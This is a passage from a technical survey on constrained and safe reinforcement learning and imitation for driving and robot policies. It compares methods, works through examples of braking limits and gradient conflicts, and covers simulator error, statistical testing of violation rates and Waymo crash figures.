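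| Method | Speed (m/s) | Which side gives way | What it bounds | Performance lost | How the conflict shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22 | Constraint | Nothing | None | Not at all: the loss is low |
| Quadratic penalty | 20.02–21 | Both | Nothing exactly | Up to 2 m/s | Imitation loss and penalty both stay above zero |
| Lagrange multiplier | 20 | Objective, once training converges | The average | 2 m/s, more after an overshoot | The multiplier stays above zero |
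| Cost budget | 22 on a tenth of trips, otherwise 20 | Objective on most trips | The average | 2 m/s on nine trips in ten | Cost settles at the budget |
| Projection | 20 | Objective | Every plan | 2 m/s, plus any loss of realism | Large corrections to the output |
| Run-time filter | 20 | Objective | Every run, if its model is right | 2 m/s, plus any chattering | Frequent interventions |
| Planner with a learned model | 20, or 21 if the model overrates the brakes | Objective, where the model predicts danger | Every run, if the model is right | 2 m/s | Many rejected plans |

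A bound on the average does little to limit violations in single runs. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a task with a simulated ant. Both exceeded the budget by an average of about 2.2 per episode. The first went over in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and the second in 36%, by about 6. If harm rises steeply with the size of a violation, the first method is more dangerous, even though it goes over budget half as often.

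### When reward and cost gradients conflict

The stopping example has one variable, so the car can only become safer by moving away from the demonstrations. A neural network has millions of weights, and some changes to them may improve the reward without raising the cost.

Let $g_r$ be the direction in the weights that raises the reward fastest, and $g_c$ the direction that raises the cost fastest. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a gradient conflict as $\langle g_r,g_c\rangle>0$, which means that a step towards more reward also increases the cost. The usual remedy is to remove the part of the reward gradient that points along the cost gradient:

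$$g_r^{\perp}=g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

With reward gradient $g_r=(3,4)$ and cost gradient $g_c=(1,0)$, an ordinary step of size 0.1 raises the reward by about 2.5 and the cost by 0.3. The projected direction is $(0,4)$, and a step of the same size along it raises the reward by 1.6 and leaves the cost unchanged. In the stopping example, the two gradients lie on one line, so the projection is zero.

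Methods differ in which gradients they reconcile. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes three of them. PCGrad, which comes from multi-task learning, removes the parts of each gradient that oppose the others. GradS handles conflicts between several safety constraints, and PCRPO handles conflicts between reward and safety. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) looks for conflicts between gradients with respect to the actions instead of the weights. Where the predicted cost is above the limit, it explores only in directions that raise reward and lower cost.

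Fan and colleagues argue that many methods also keep the cost too far below the budget. They prove that if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds the budget, every optimal policy within the budget uses all of it. Unused budget can therefore be a sign of lost reward. In the numerical example, the fraction in the formula equals 3, so each unit of unused budget means about 3 units of lost reward. Their method adds a second component to the update that moves the cost towards the budget, whether it is above or below.

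On one Safety-Gymnasium task, this approach earned more reward than two other methods, both of which stayed well under the cost limit. One task is weak evidence, and the approach suits only costs that are acceptable up to the limit. As with CPO, slightly underestimating the cost causes a violation.

### An early experiment on imitation and safety

In driving, the conflict is often between resembling humans and avoiding collisions. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) measured this conflict on recordings from a German roundabout, using a policy that controlled only how far the car advanced along a fixed path. GAIL rewarded driving that a second network could not distinguish from a human's. PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, used a penalty for collisions and a reward for progress. The paper's own method,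 MOPPO, used both rewards and applied PCGrad when their gradients conflicted.

The tests used 128 new scenes, first with log replay and then with vehicles that reacted to the car. "Mixed" training used both kinds of traffic, while the models in the other rows were trained on log replay only.

| Training | Distance from human driver at 15 s | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, reactive traffic |
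|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| PPO | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| Both rewards added together | 6.11 m | 32% | 77% |
| MOPPO | 4.60 m | 28% | 66% |
| PPO, mixed | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% |
| MOPPO, mixed | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |

GAIL and PPO show a clear trade-off between imitation and safety, but the method in the last row is safer than PPO in log replay and matches GAIL on imitation. At least part of the trade-off therefore came from the methods. The gradient projection explains only some of the improvement. Compared with adding the rewards, it reduced collisions in log replay by about five scenes out of 128, and mixed traffic then cut the collision rate from 28% to 10%. In reactive traffic, PPO with mixed training was still safer than MOPPO.

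### Budgets that no policy can meet

Kushwaha and colleagues state that the standard constrained MDP assumes at least one policy satisfies all the constraints. The Lagrangian method does not check this. If the budget is 5 and the lowest achievable cost is 8, a step size of 0.05 raises the multiplier by at least 0.15 at every update. After 1,000 updates, the multiplier is at least 150 and the reward hardly affects training.

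In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this failure. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal under the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced that constraint with one the character could meet. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Performance did not recover.

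Their fix is to normalise the multipliers so that the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. Training then remained stable. But normalising does not make an impossible constraint possible, and the reward's weight can fall to almost nothing during the search for a feasible policy.

Designers can check beforehand whether any policy can meet a cost budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from a given state. If that cost is no greater than the budget, the budget is achievable. Estimating the lowest cost requires solving a reinforcement learning problem with cost as the only objective, so the answer is approximate for a large network.

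The multiplier itself also gives a warning. Each update raises it by at least the step size $\alpha$ times the excess cost, so over $K$ updates

$$\text{average excess cost}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\alpha K}$$

If the multiplier levels off, the right side of the bound shrinks towards zero and the long-run average cost meets the budget. The bound does not guarantee this if the multiplier keeps climbing steadily. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound of this kind and notes that it does not limit how many episodes exceed the budget.

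The multiplier can keep climbing even when the budget can be met. The same work constructs a problem in which a safe action exists, but the learned cost predictor assigns zero cost to the unsafe one. The multiplier grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe, because multiplying a predicted cost of zero never produces a penalty. Relaxing the budget would not fix this, since the error is in the cost predictor.

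### Two constraints that cannot both hold

Two reasonable constraints can be impossible to satisfy together. In the earlier pedestrian example, stopping in time requires braking at 6.25 m/s², but the comfort cap is 5 m/s².

With two quadratic penalties of equal and large weight, the car brakes at about 5.6 m/s², halfway between the comfort limit and the deceleration needed to stop in time. It breaks the comfort rule and still hits the pedestrian at about 3 m/s. Two Lagrange multipliers with equal step sizes give the same deceleration, and both keep growing because neither constraint is met. An exact projection has no solution because no action satisfies both constraints. Only ranking the constraints, as Andrews and colleagues do, stops the car in time.

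The ranking has to come from the designer. Nothing in the two formulas indicates that a pedestrian matters more than comfort.

Constraints can also interfere with each other without being contradictory. Roy and colleagues searched for fixed penalty weights that would make their character reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy. They tried seven values for each weight. When the marker constraint was the only one, every weight satisfied it and many also gave good performance. Adding the lava constraint left 2 good combinations out of 49, and with all three constraints none of the 343 combinations worked.

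Adjusting the multipliers during training avoids the search, but it also works poorly with many constraints. The character could complete the task while satisfying any one of five constraints, but when all five applied together, it satisfied them and stopped pursuing the goal.

### Safety by inaction

A vehicle can obey a speed limit most easily by staying parked. An imitation loss strongly discourages this: in the stopping example, the loss is 242 for standing still and 2 for driving at 20 m/s. A reward for progress discourages it only while the penalty for violations is small.

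The delivery robot's detour has a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, while staying at the depot has zero reward and zero cost. If the multiplier rises above 6, the detour is worth less than staying. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes out on half the trips. If the multiplier overshoots to 7, the robot stays in until the unused budget brings the multiplier down again. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, so the robot may stop going out for good, even if there is a safe route it has not yet found.

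CPO can get stuck for a different reason. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example that resembles a robot at the entrance to a corridor. The corridor has two doors, one leading to the goal and one to an accident. If the untrained robot enters half the time and then picks a door at random, CPO's recovery step reduces the cost as fast as possible, partly by making the robot enter less often. Later updates never raise the chance of entering above its starting value, even after the robot has learned which door is safe.

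SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, normally 75%, of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version provably reaches zero cost and the best reward among zero-cost policies.

They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. Each cell gives the average reward, counting episodes with any violation as zero, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

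| Algorithm | Car driving in a circle | Point robot reaching goals | Car reaching goals | Hopper with speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.3 / 86% | −0.73 / 82% | 880 / 100% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 11 / 81% | 0.09 / 79% | 0.23 / 75% | 72 / 60% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 7.5 / 86% | 1.3 / 47% | 1.2 / 45% | 510 / 58% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 1.6 / 68% | 1.4 / 66% | 860 / 100% |

CPO's policies did worse on the goal tasks than a robot that stood still, which would score about zero. On the circle task, its updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. SB-TRPO earned useful rewards on every task, but a third of its episodes on the goal tasks contained a violation, far from the zero-cost target.

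Roy and colleagues prevented inaction by also making success a constraint. They required the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and used the multiplier for this constraint to strengthen the reward for progress. The character then reached the goal while satisfying all five behavioural constraints. But a success constraint can make the problem infeasible. If the delivery robot has to complete 99% of its trips, its lowest possible cost is 9.9, so no policy can meet a budget of 5.

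### Corrections that confuse an imitation model

Correcting an action does not end the conflict, because the model must then act from the state that the correction produced. A filter that steers a robot arm around a moving object can take it to positions that are not in any demonstration, which is another source of distribution shift.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested two safety methods for diffusion policies controlling a simulated arm while a ball moved across the table. They trained each policy on 200 human demonstrations. One method, a control barrier function, pushed the arm away from the ball. The other, the researchers' own filter, PACS, kept the arm on its planned path and slowed or stopped it when a collision was possible.

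| Filter | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact with a moving arm | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, light contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The figures are success rates over 100 runs. Part of PACS's drop in success rate may not come from braking. A further test without safety checks, labelled "off", averaged 70%. If this test used PACS's own trajectory planner with the filter disabled, as seems likely, the planner caused most of the drop.

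Braking worked because the policy received only camera images and joint angles, so its inputs were the same whether the arm was slowed or moving at full speed. Many driving models also receive the car's speed, so an unusually low speed could put them in a state unlike those in their training data. Braking also can't help when the only safe response is to move out of the way.

A filter may interfere little with an imitation model that is already good. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested the same learned filter on a strong and a weak diffusion policy for a robot arm, and found that it did not intervene unnecessarily on the strong one.

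### Does safety have to cost performance?

A constraint can never raise the best achievable reward, and it lowers that reward if every unconstrained optimum breaks the constraint. A 10-kilometre trip takes 455 seconds at 22 m/s but 500 seconds at a limit of 20 m/s, and no algorithm can recover those 45 seconds while obeying the limit. Researchers can disagree, though, about how much of the lost reward in a given experiment is unavoidable.

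In a small problem, we can calculate how much reward is lost to the constraint and how much to the training method. The delivery robot earns 100 without a constraint and at most 75 within a budget of 25, so the constraint reduces the reward by 25. If training settles on the detour alone, the robot earns 60, and the further loss of 15 is due to the method. We can't separate the two losses on the benchmarks because the best safe reward is unknown, so the most informative comparisons are between methods that are equally safe.

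Methods can lose much more performance than the constraint requires. On the circle task, CPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in 99% of episodes, but SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much reward. Römer and colleagues raised the average success rate from 4% to about 70% by changing how the filter intervened. BC-SAC could also recover much of its lost progress without a major increase in failures. The separation theorem supports the same conclusion, since a perfect filter reduces reward no more than the constraint itself does.

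Wagner and colleagues also loosened the constraint for the other algorithms, raising the limit from 0 to 15. The algorithms became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward, which suggests that the strict limit was not what had kept their reward down.

Other results do look like a real trade-off between reward and safety. On the harder tasks, the looser limit raised reward modestly but clearly reduced safety. Changing the share of cost reduction that SB-TRPO requires traded safety against reward almost linearly. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the algorithms with the highest rewards on the three navigation tasks had about twice the cost of the better SGPC version, whose reward was 4–9% lower.

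The very large losses in performance have thus mostly come from flaws in the methods, while a loss of a few per cent could come from the constraint itself. Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots. It is not known how much the method or the constraint reduces performance for cars in real traffic, where other drivers respond to a more cautious vehicle.

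## Which methods need simulator rollouts, and how to test against simulator error

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators. A simulator can inaccurately model the vehicle, such as how hard it brakes, or how other drivers react. The methods need different amounts of simulation, but almost all depend on some assumption about the vehicle.

### The rollouts each method needs

| Rollouts needed | Methods | Reported scale |
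|---|---|---|
| None | Plain cloning, altered demonstrations, penalties on a fixed dataset, kinematic layers, projection, offline cost-budget methods, barrier-function filters | No runs; ChauffeurNet used 26 million recorded examples |
| Scores for fixed candidates | Hydra-MDP | 8,192 four-second trajectories per training scene |
| Repeated runs of the current policy | DAgger, BC-SAC, CPO, Lagrangian methods, self-play | 15 laps for DAgger in a racing game; 1–20 million steps on Safety-Gymnasium; 2.4 billion km for TerraTransfer++ |
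| Imagined runs in a learned model | SafeDreamer, SOOPER, SafeDojo | To fit the model: 2 million simulator steps for SafeDreamer, 1,500 simulator runs per four tasks for SafeDojo |
| A short simulation at each decision | PDM-Closed, model predictive shielding, SafeDreamer's planner | 15 runs of four seconds; one run; 3,000 imagined runs of 15 steps |

Some methods fit two rows. For example, fine-tuning on the NAVSIM score samples new trajectories from the current policy but scores each one as a fixed plan.

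Kinematic layers and barrier-function filters need a dynamics equation but no rollouts. Reinforcement learning needs many rollouts, but it can treat the simulator as a black box because the algorithm only needs the states that the simulator returns.

Scoring fixed candidates takes much less computation than running a policy, but it leaves out most of the interaction. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such methods simulate each trajectory to the end without replanning. Other road users usually do not react either. For example, the learned planners PlanTF and Pluto use log replay for them.

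Imitation learning can need as many rollouts as reinforcement learning. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, combined DAgger with self-play. Their camera-based model drives every vehicle in the simulation, and a teacher with access to exact positions provides the path that the teacher would have driven from each state. They chose this over reinforcement learning from images, which would have needed far more steps.

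The largest training runs are practical only in simulators that draw no images. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained self-play planners for 100 billion steps of 0.1 seconds each, about 317 years of driving for one vehicle, in 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The simulator used by Rowe and colleagues draws vehicles as plain boxes and runs at 50,000 steps a second on one processor, so the same number of steps would take 23 days. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraZero* that photorealistic simulators run at tens of frames per second. At 30 steps a second, 100 billion steps would take more than a century.

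### What a wrong braking figure does

Suppose the simulator assumes that the stopping car brakes at 5 m/s², but the real car manages only 4 on a damp road. At 20 m/s it then needs $20^2/(2\cdot 4)=50$ metres to stop, 10 metres more than it can see. The safe speed is

$$v\le\sqrt{2\cdot 4\cdot 40}=17.9\ \text{m/s}$$

If an obstacle appears at the edge of its view, the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

Every method that met the constraint in simulation by driving at 20 m/s now violates it. The Lagrange multiplier has settled at the value for the wrong limit, and projection moves plans to that limit. A run-time filter can catch errors that it doesn't share with the policy, but it allows 20 m/s if its own prediction also uses 5 m/s².

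Methods that need no rollouts are just as vulnerable to an error in the braking rate if their formula for the safe set uses it. Plain cloning doesn't use the braking rate, but it copies the drivers' speed of 22 m/s.

A dynamics model learned from the real car could correctly predict how hard the car can brake on damp roads, but only if the recordings include hard braking on those roads, since gentle braking does not reveal the maximum.

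### Margins and randomised physics

The simplest protection is to assume weaker brakes than the car probably has. A constraint based on braking at 4 m/s² limits the car to 17.9 m/s, which is safe for any braking rate of 4 m/s² or more. A 10-kilometre trip then takes 559 seconds instead of 500, even when the car can brake at 5 m/s².

Another approach is to randomise the physics, for example by varying the simulated car's braking rate between runs. The effect depends on whether the constraint applies to the average stopping distance or to every run. Suppose the braking rate is drawn uniformly from 4 to 6 m/s². If the average stopping distance must be at most 40 metres, the policy can drive at up to 19.9 m/s, barely slower than without randomisation. The limit drops to 17.9 m/s if the car must stop within 40 metres in every run.

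*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested randomised physics on a model race car and a four-legged robot. It trained policies in simulation with a limit on the average cost over all the random settings. The policies stayed within the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines.

They also derived a bound on the real cost:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

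The first term on the right is the average cost over the simulated settings $\xi$. $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulator's next states and the real machine's, averaged over the states and actions that occur in simulation. $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states.

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.99, the average gap is 1 centimetre per step and $L$ is 2 per metre, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to $99\times 2\times 0.01=1.98$. To guarantee that the real machine stays within a budget of 10, training has to keep the simulated cost to about 8.

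Measuring $D$ requires data from the real machine, which the method is meant to do without. As and colleagues therefore estimate $D$ from the simulator. They simulate each action under several random settings and add the weighted spread of the resulting states to the cost. SOOPER's penalty is similar but uses learned networks instead of simulator settings.

With this penalty, both real machines stayed within budget. The race car also earned more reward than with plain randomisation, because the policy trained with plain randomisation was less cautious and often overshot its target. The averages come from only five trials with the car and ten with the robot, so they are weak evidence about rare violations.

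Like the disagreement between SOOPER's networks, the spread can miss an error that all the settings share, such as ignoring tyre slip. But when As and colleagues tested one such case, a simulated race car whose training simulator left out some of the physics, their method was the only one of four to meet the constraint.

### Measuring the gap

When the real machine is available, engineers can measure the quantity that matters directly. If 59 independent brake tests all reach a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops in the same conditions will too. This result would not apply to ice unless some of the tests took place on ice.

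Measurements also help a policy that can adapt to its vehicle. Wu and colleagues randomise each vehicle's acceleration, steering and speed limits and include the values in the network's input. A policy trained this way could drive the stopping car at 20 m/s with good brakes and 17.9 m/s with weak ones, instead of always driving slowly enough for the worst brakes. But it would need the right values for the real car.

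### Replayed and reactive traffic

Errors in simulating other drivers' behavior are harder to bound, because no equation describes how people react. Log replay can make a test too hard, since a replayed driver never brakes for the car being tested. It can also make a test too easy. Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a model can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear in the recording, when in real traffic it would have to negotiate one.

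The usual alternative, the IDM, reacts mainly to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it may not make room for a merging car. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM with a learned traffic model for the vehicles most likely to interact with the car being tested, and keeps log replay for the rest. Vehicles controlled by the learned model moved in more varied ways than IDM vehicles and more like the recorded ones.

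Replacing IDM traffic with learned traffic reversed the ranking of two planners on a set of hard scenes. PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. Testing with only one traffic model can therefore lead to choosing a planner that does worse under another.

The effect of switching from log replay to the IDM also depends on the planner. On nuPlan's standard scenes, *MDG* (2025) lists a score drop from 89.9 to 82.8 for the learned Diffusion Planner but only from 92.8 to 92.1 for PDM-Closed.

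Learned traffic has its own errors, which can be hard to tell apart from the planner's. Yadav and Meisen therefore tested with log replay, although they trained with a mixture of reactive and replayed vehicles. Compared with training on recordings alone, their closed-loop training reduced collisions by up to 27% on one dataset and by up to 80% at busy junctions in another. The mixture balanced immediate reactions and stable behaviour over longer runs better than either kind of traffic alone.

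### Self-play planners in unfamiliar traffic

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues published BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests whether self-play planners can handle drivers unlike the copies of themselves they trained with. It includes 1,000 scenes from Waymo recordings, chosen for dense traffic, merges, blocked lanes and difficult turns. Each planner drives the same scenes with several kinds of traffic.

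They tested their self-play planner, PDM-Closed and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid follows PDM-Closed unless all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero, in which case it simulates one second of each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions and takes the best. SMART is a traffic model that imitates human drivers, and the cautious drivers come from a self-play policy with different reward weights. Each cell gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, then the share in which the car reached its goal.

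| Traffic | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5% / 97% | 0.9% / 31% | 0.9% / 85% |
| IDM | 4.0% / 80% | 1.7% / 25% | 0.5% / 67% |
| SMART | 4.6% / 82% | 1.0% / 31% | 2.9% / 75% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% / 76% | 1.0% / 17% | 1.7% / 67% |
| Log replay | 21.2% / 64% | 3.1% / 21% | 14.6% / 57% |

The self-play planner collided eight times as often with IDM traffic as with copies of itself. Chance does not explain this difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2.9–5.4% with IDM traffic and 0.2–1.2% with copies. A reacting driver would probably have prevented some of the collisions in log replay, but that does not explain the collisions with IDM or SMART traffic, which does react.

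Longer training did not eliminate the difference in collision rates. When copies of the planner drove the other vehicles, its collision rate was near zero at every training stage that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. With IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily as training continued.

PDM-Closed collided less often in most kinds of traffic, partly because it made little progress. It reached its goal in less than a third of the scenes.

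On these scenes, the hybrid's score declined when it simulated the policy's actions for more than about a second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that other vehicles keep their current velocity, which makes the planner too cautious over longer periods.

Training with more varied partners may help more than training for longer. In nuPlan's IDM traffic, the self-play planner scored 67, while Gigaflow scored 93.8. Gigaflow trained with simulated drivers that each had different reward weights, and without IDM vehicles, so the test traffic differed from its training traffic. The two systems also differ in scale and reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

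The planner by Wu and colleagues scored 94.2 on the same test, but it had trained among IDM vehicles, so this result is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar traffic. It also scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as construction zones and accident sites, after training on many similar situations. The self-play planner scored 42.1 on InterPlan.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for testing whether a trajectory model obeys a constraint:

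1. Define a violation as an event that either happens in a run or doesn't, such as driving too fast to stop within view. Fix the length of a run in advance.
2. Run the model in closed loop, in a different simulator from the one used in training if possible. Include the weakest brakes and the longest delays that measurements allow.
3. Run every scene with the safety filter and again without it, and count the filter's interventions.
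4. Repeat the runs with several kinds of traffic, including at least one that the model did not meet in training.
5. Test randomly chosen scenes and hard scenes, and report them separately.
6. Report the violations with a confidence interval, alongside progress or the share of goals reached.

The runs without the filter show how much the system relies on it. Suppose the policy alone violates the constraint in 2% of runs and the filter stops 99% of these violations. The combined rate is then 0.02%, but it could return to 2% if the filter received stale data.

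A result of zero violations also needs an interval. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no violations in 600 runs, the violation rate could still be about 0.5%, or one run in 200. Supporting a claim of at most one violation in 100,000 runs would require about 300,000 runs without a violation.

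A violation rate estimated from only a few violations is uncertain. Three violations in 600 runs give an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.5%. Comparing two methods takes more runs. Each method needs about 4,700 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 0.5% and 1%.

The formulas assume independent runs. If a tester runs 20 scenes 30 times each and the scene largely determines the outcome, the 600 runs provide little more information than 20 independent runs would. Observing zero violations would then be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 14%.

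Testing on hard scenes reveals failures in fewer runs, but the violation rate in those scenes differs from the rate in ordinary driving. To combine the two into an overall rate, the tester has to know how common hard scenes are. If they make up 1% of driving and the car violates the constraint in 5% of them, they contribute 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

None of these intervals accounts for simulator error. If the simulator uses the wrong braking figure, the stopping car could complete a million simulated runs at 20 m/s without a violation, even though the real car would exceed its safe speed on every trip. A few brake tests on the real car would reveal more about this error than another million simulated runs.

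### What road mileage can and cannot show

Driving on real roads removes simulator error. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

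The estimate for human drivers involves some judgement because it adjusts for where Waymo's cars drive and for an assumed 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. An independent count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

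Measuring the rate of rare events takes a great deal of driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, a car would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate.

The reduction also varied widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% lower than expected (15 against 404), but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower (88 against 169). The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those where another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car, so the 48% does not measure how well Waymo's cars keep their distance from the vehicle in front.

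The figures also do not show which part of the system prevented the crashes. The cars combine learned models with maps, sensors and other software, and the totals include no comparison of the system with and without any one safety check. The figures apply only to the places where the cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that these are urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's estimate for human drivers excludes freeways.

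Most importantly, crash counts don't measure constraint violations. Like the recorded drivers in the stopping example, a fleet could break the 20 m/s limit on every trip for millions of miles and still have an excellent crash record. To check whether it obeys the limit, engineers would have to compare each car's speed with its braking rate and its view of the road, including on all trips without incident.
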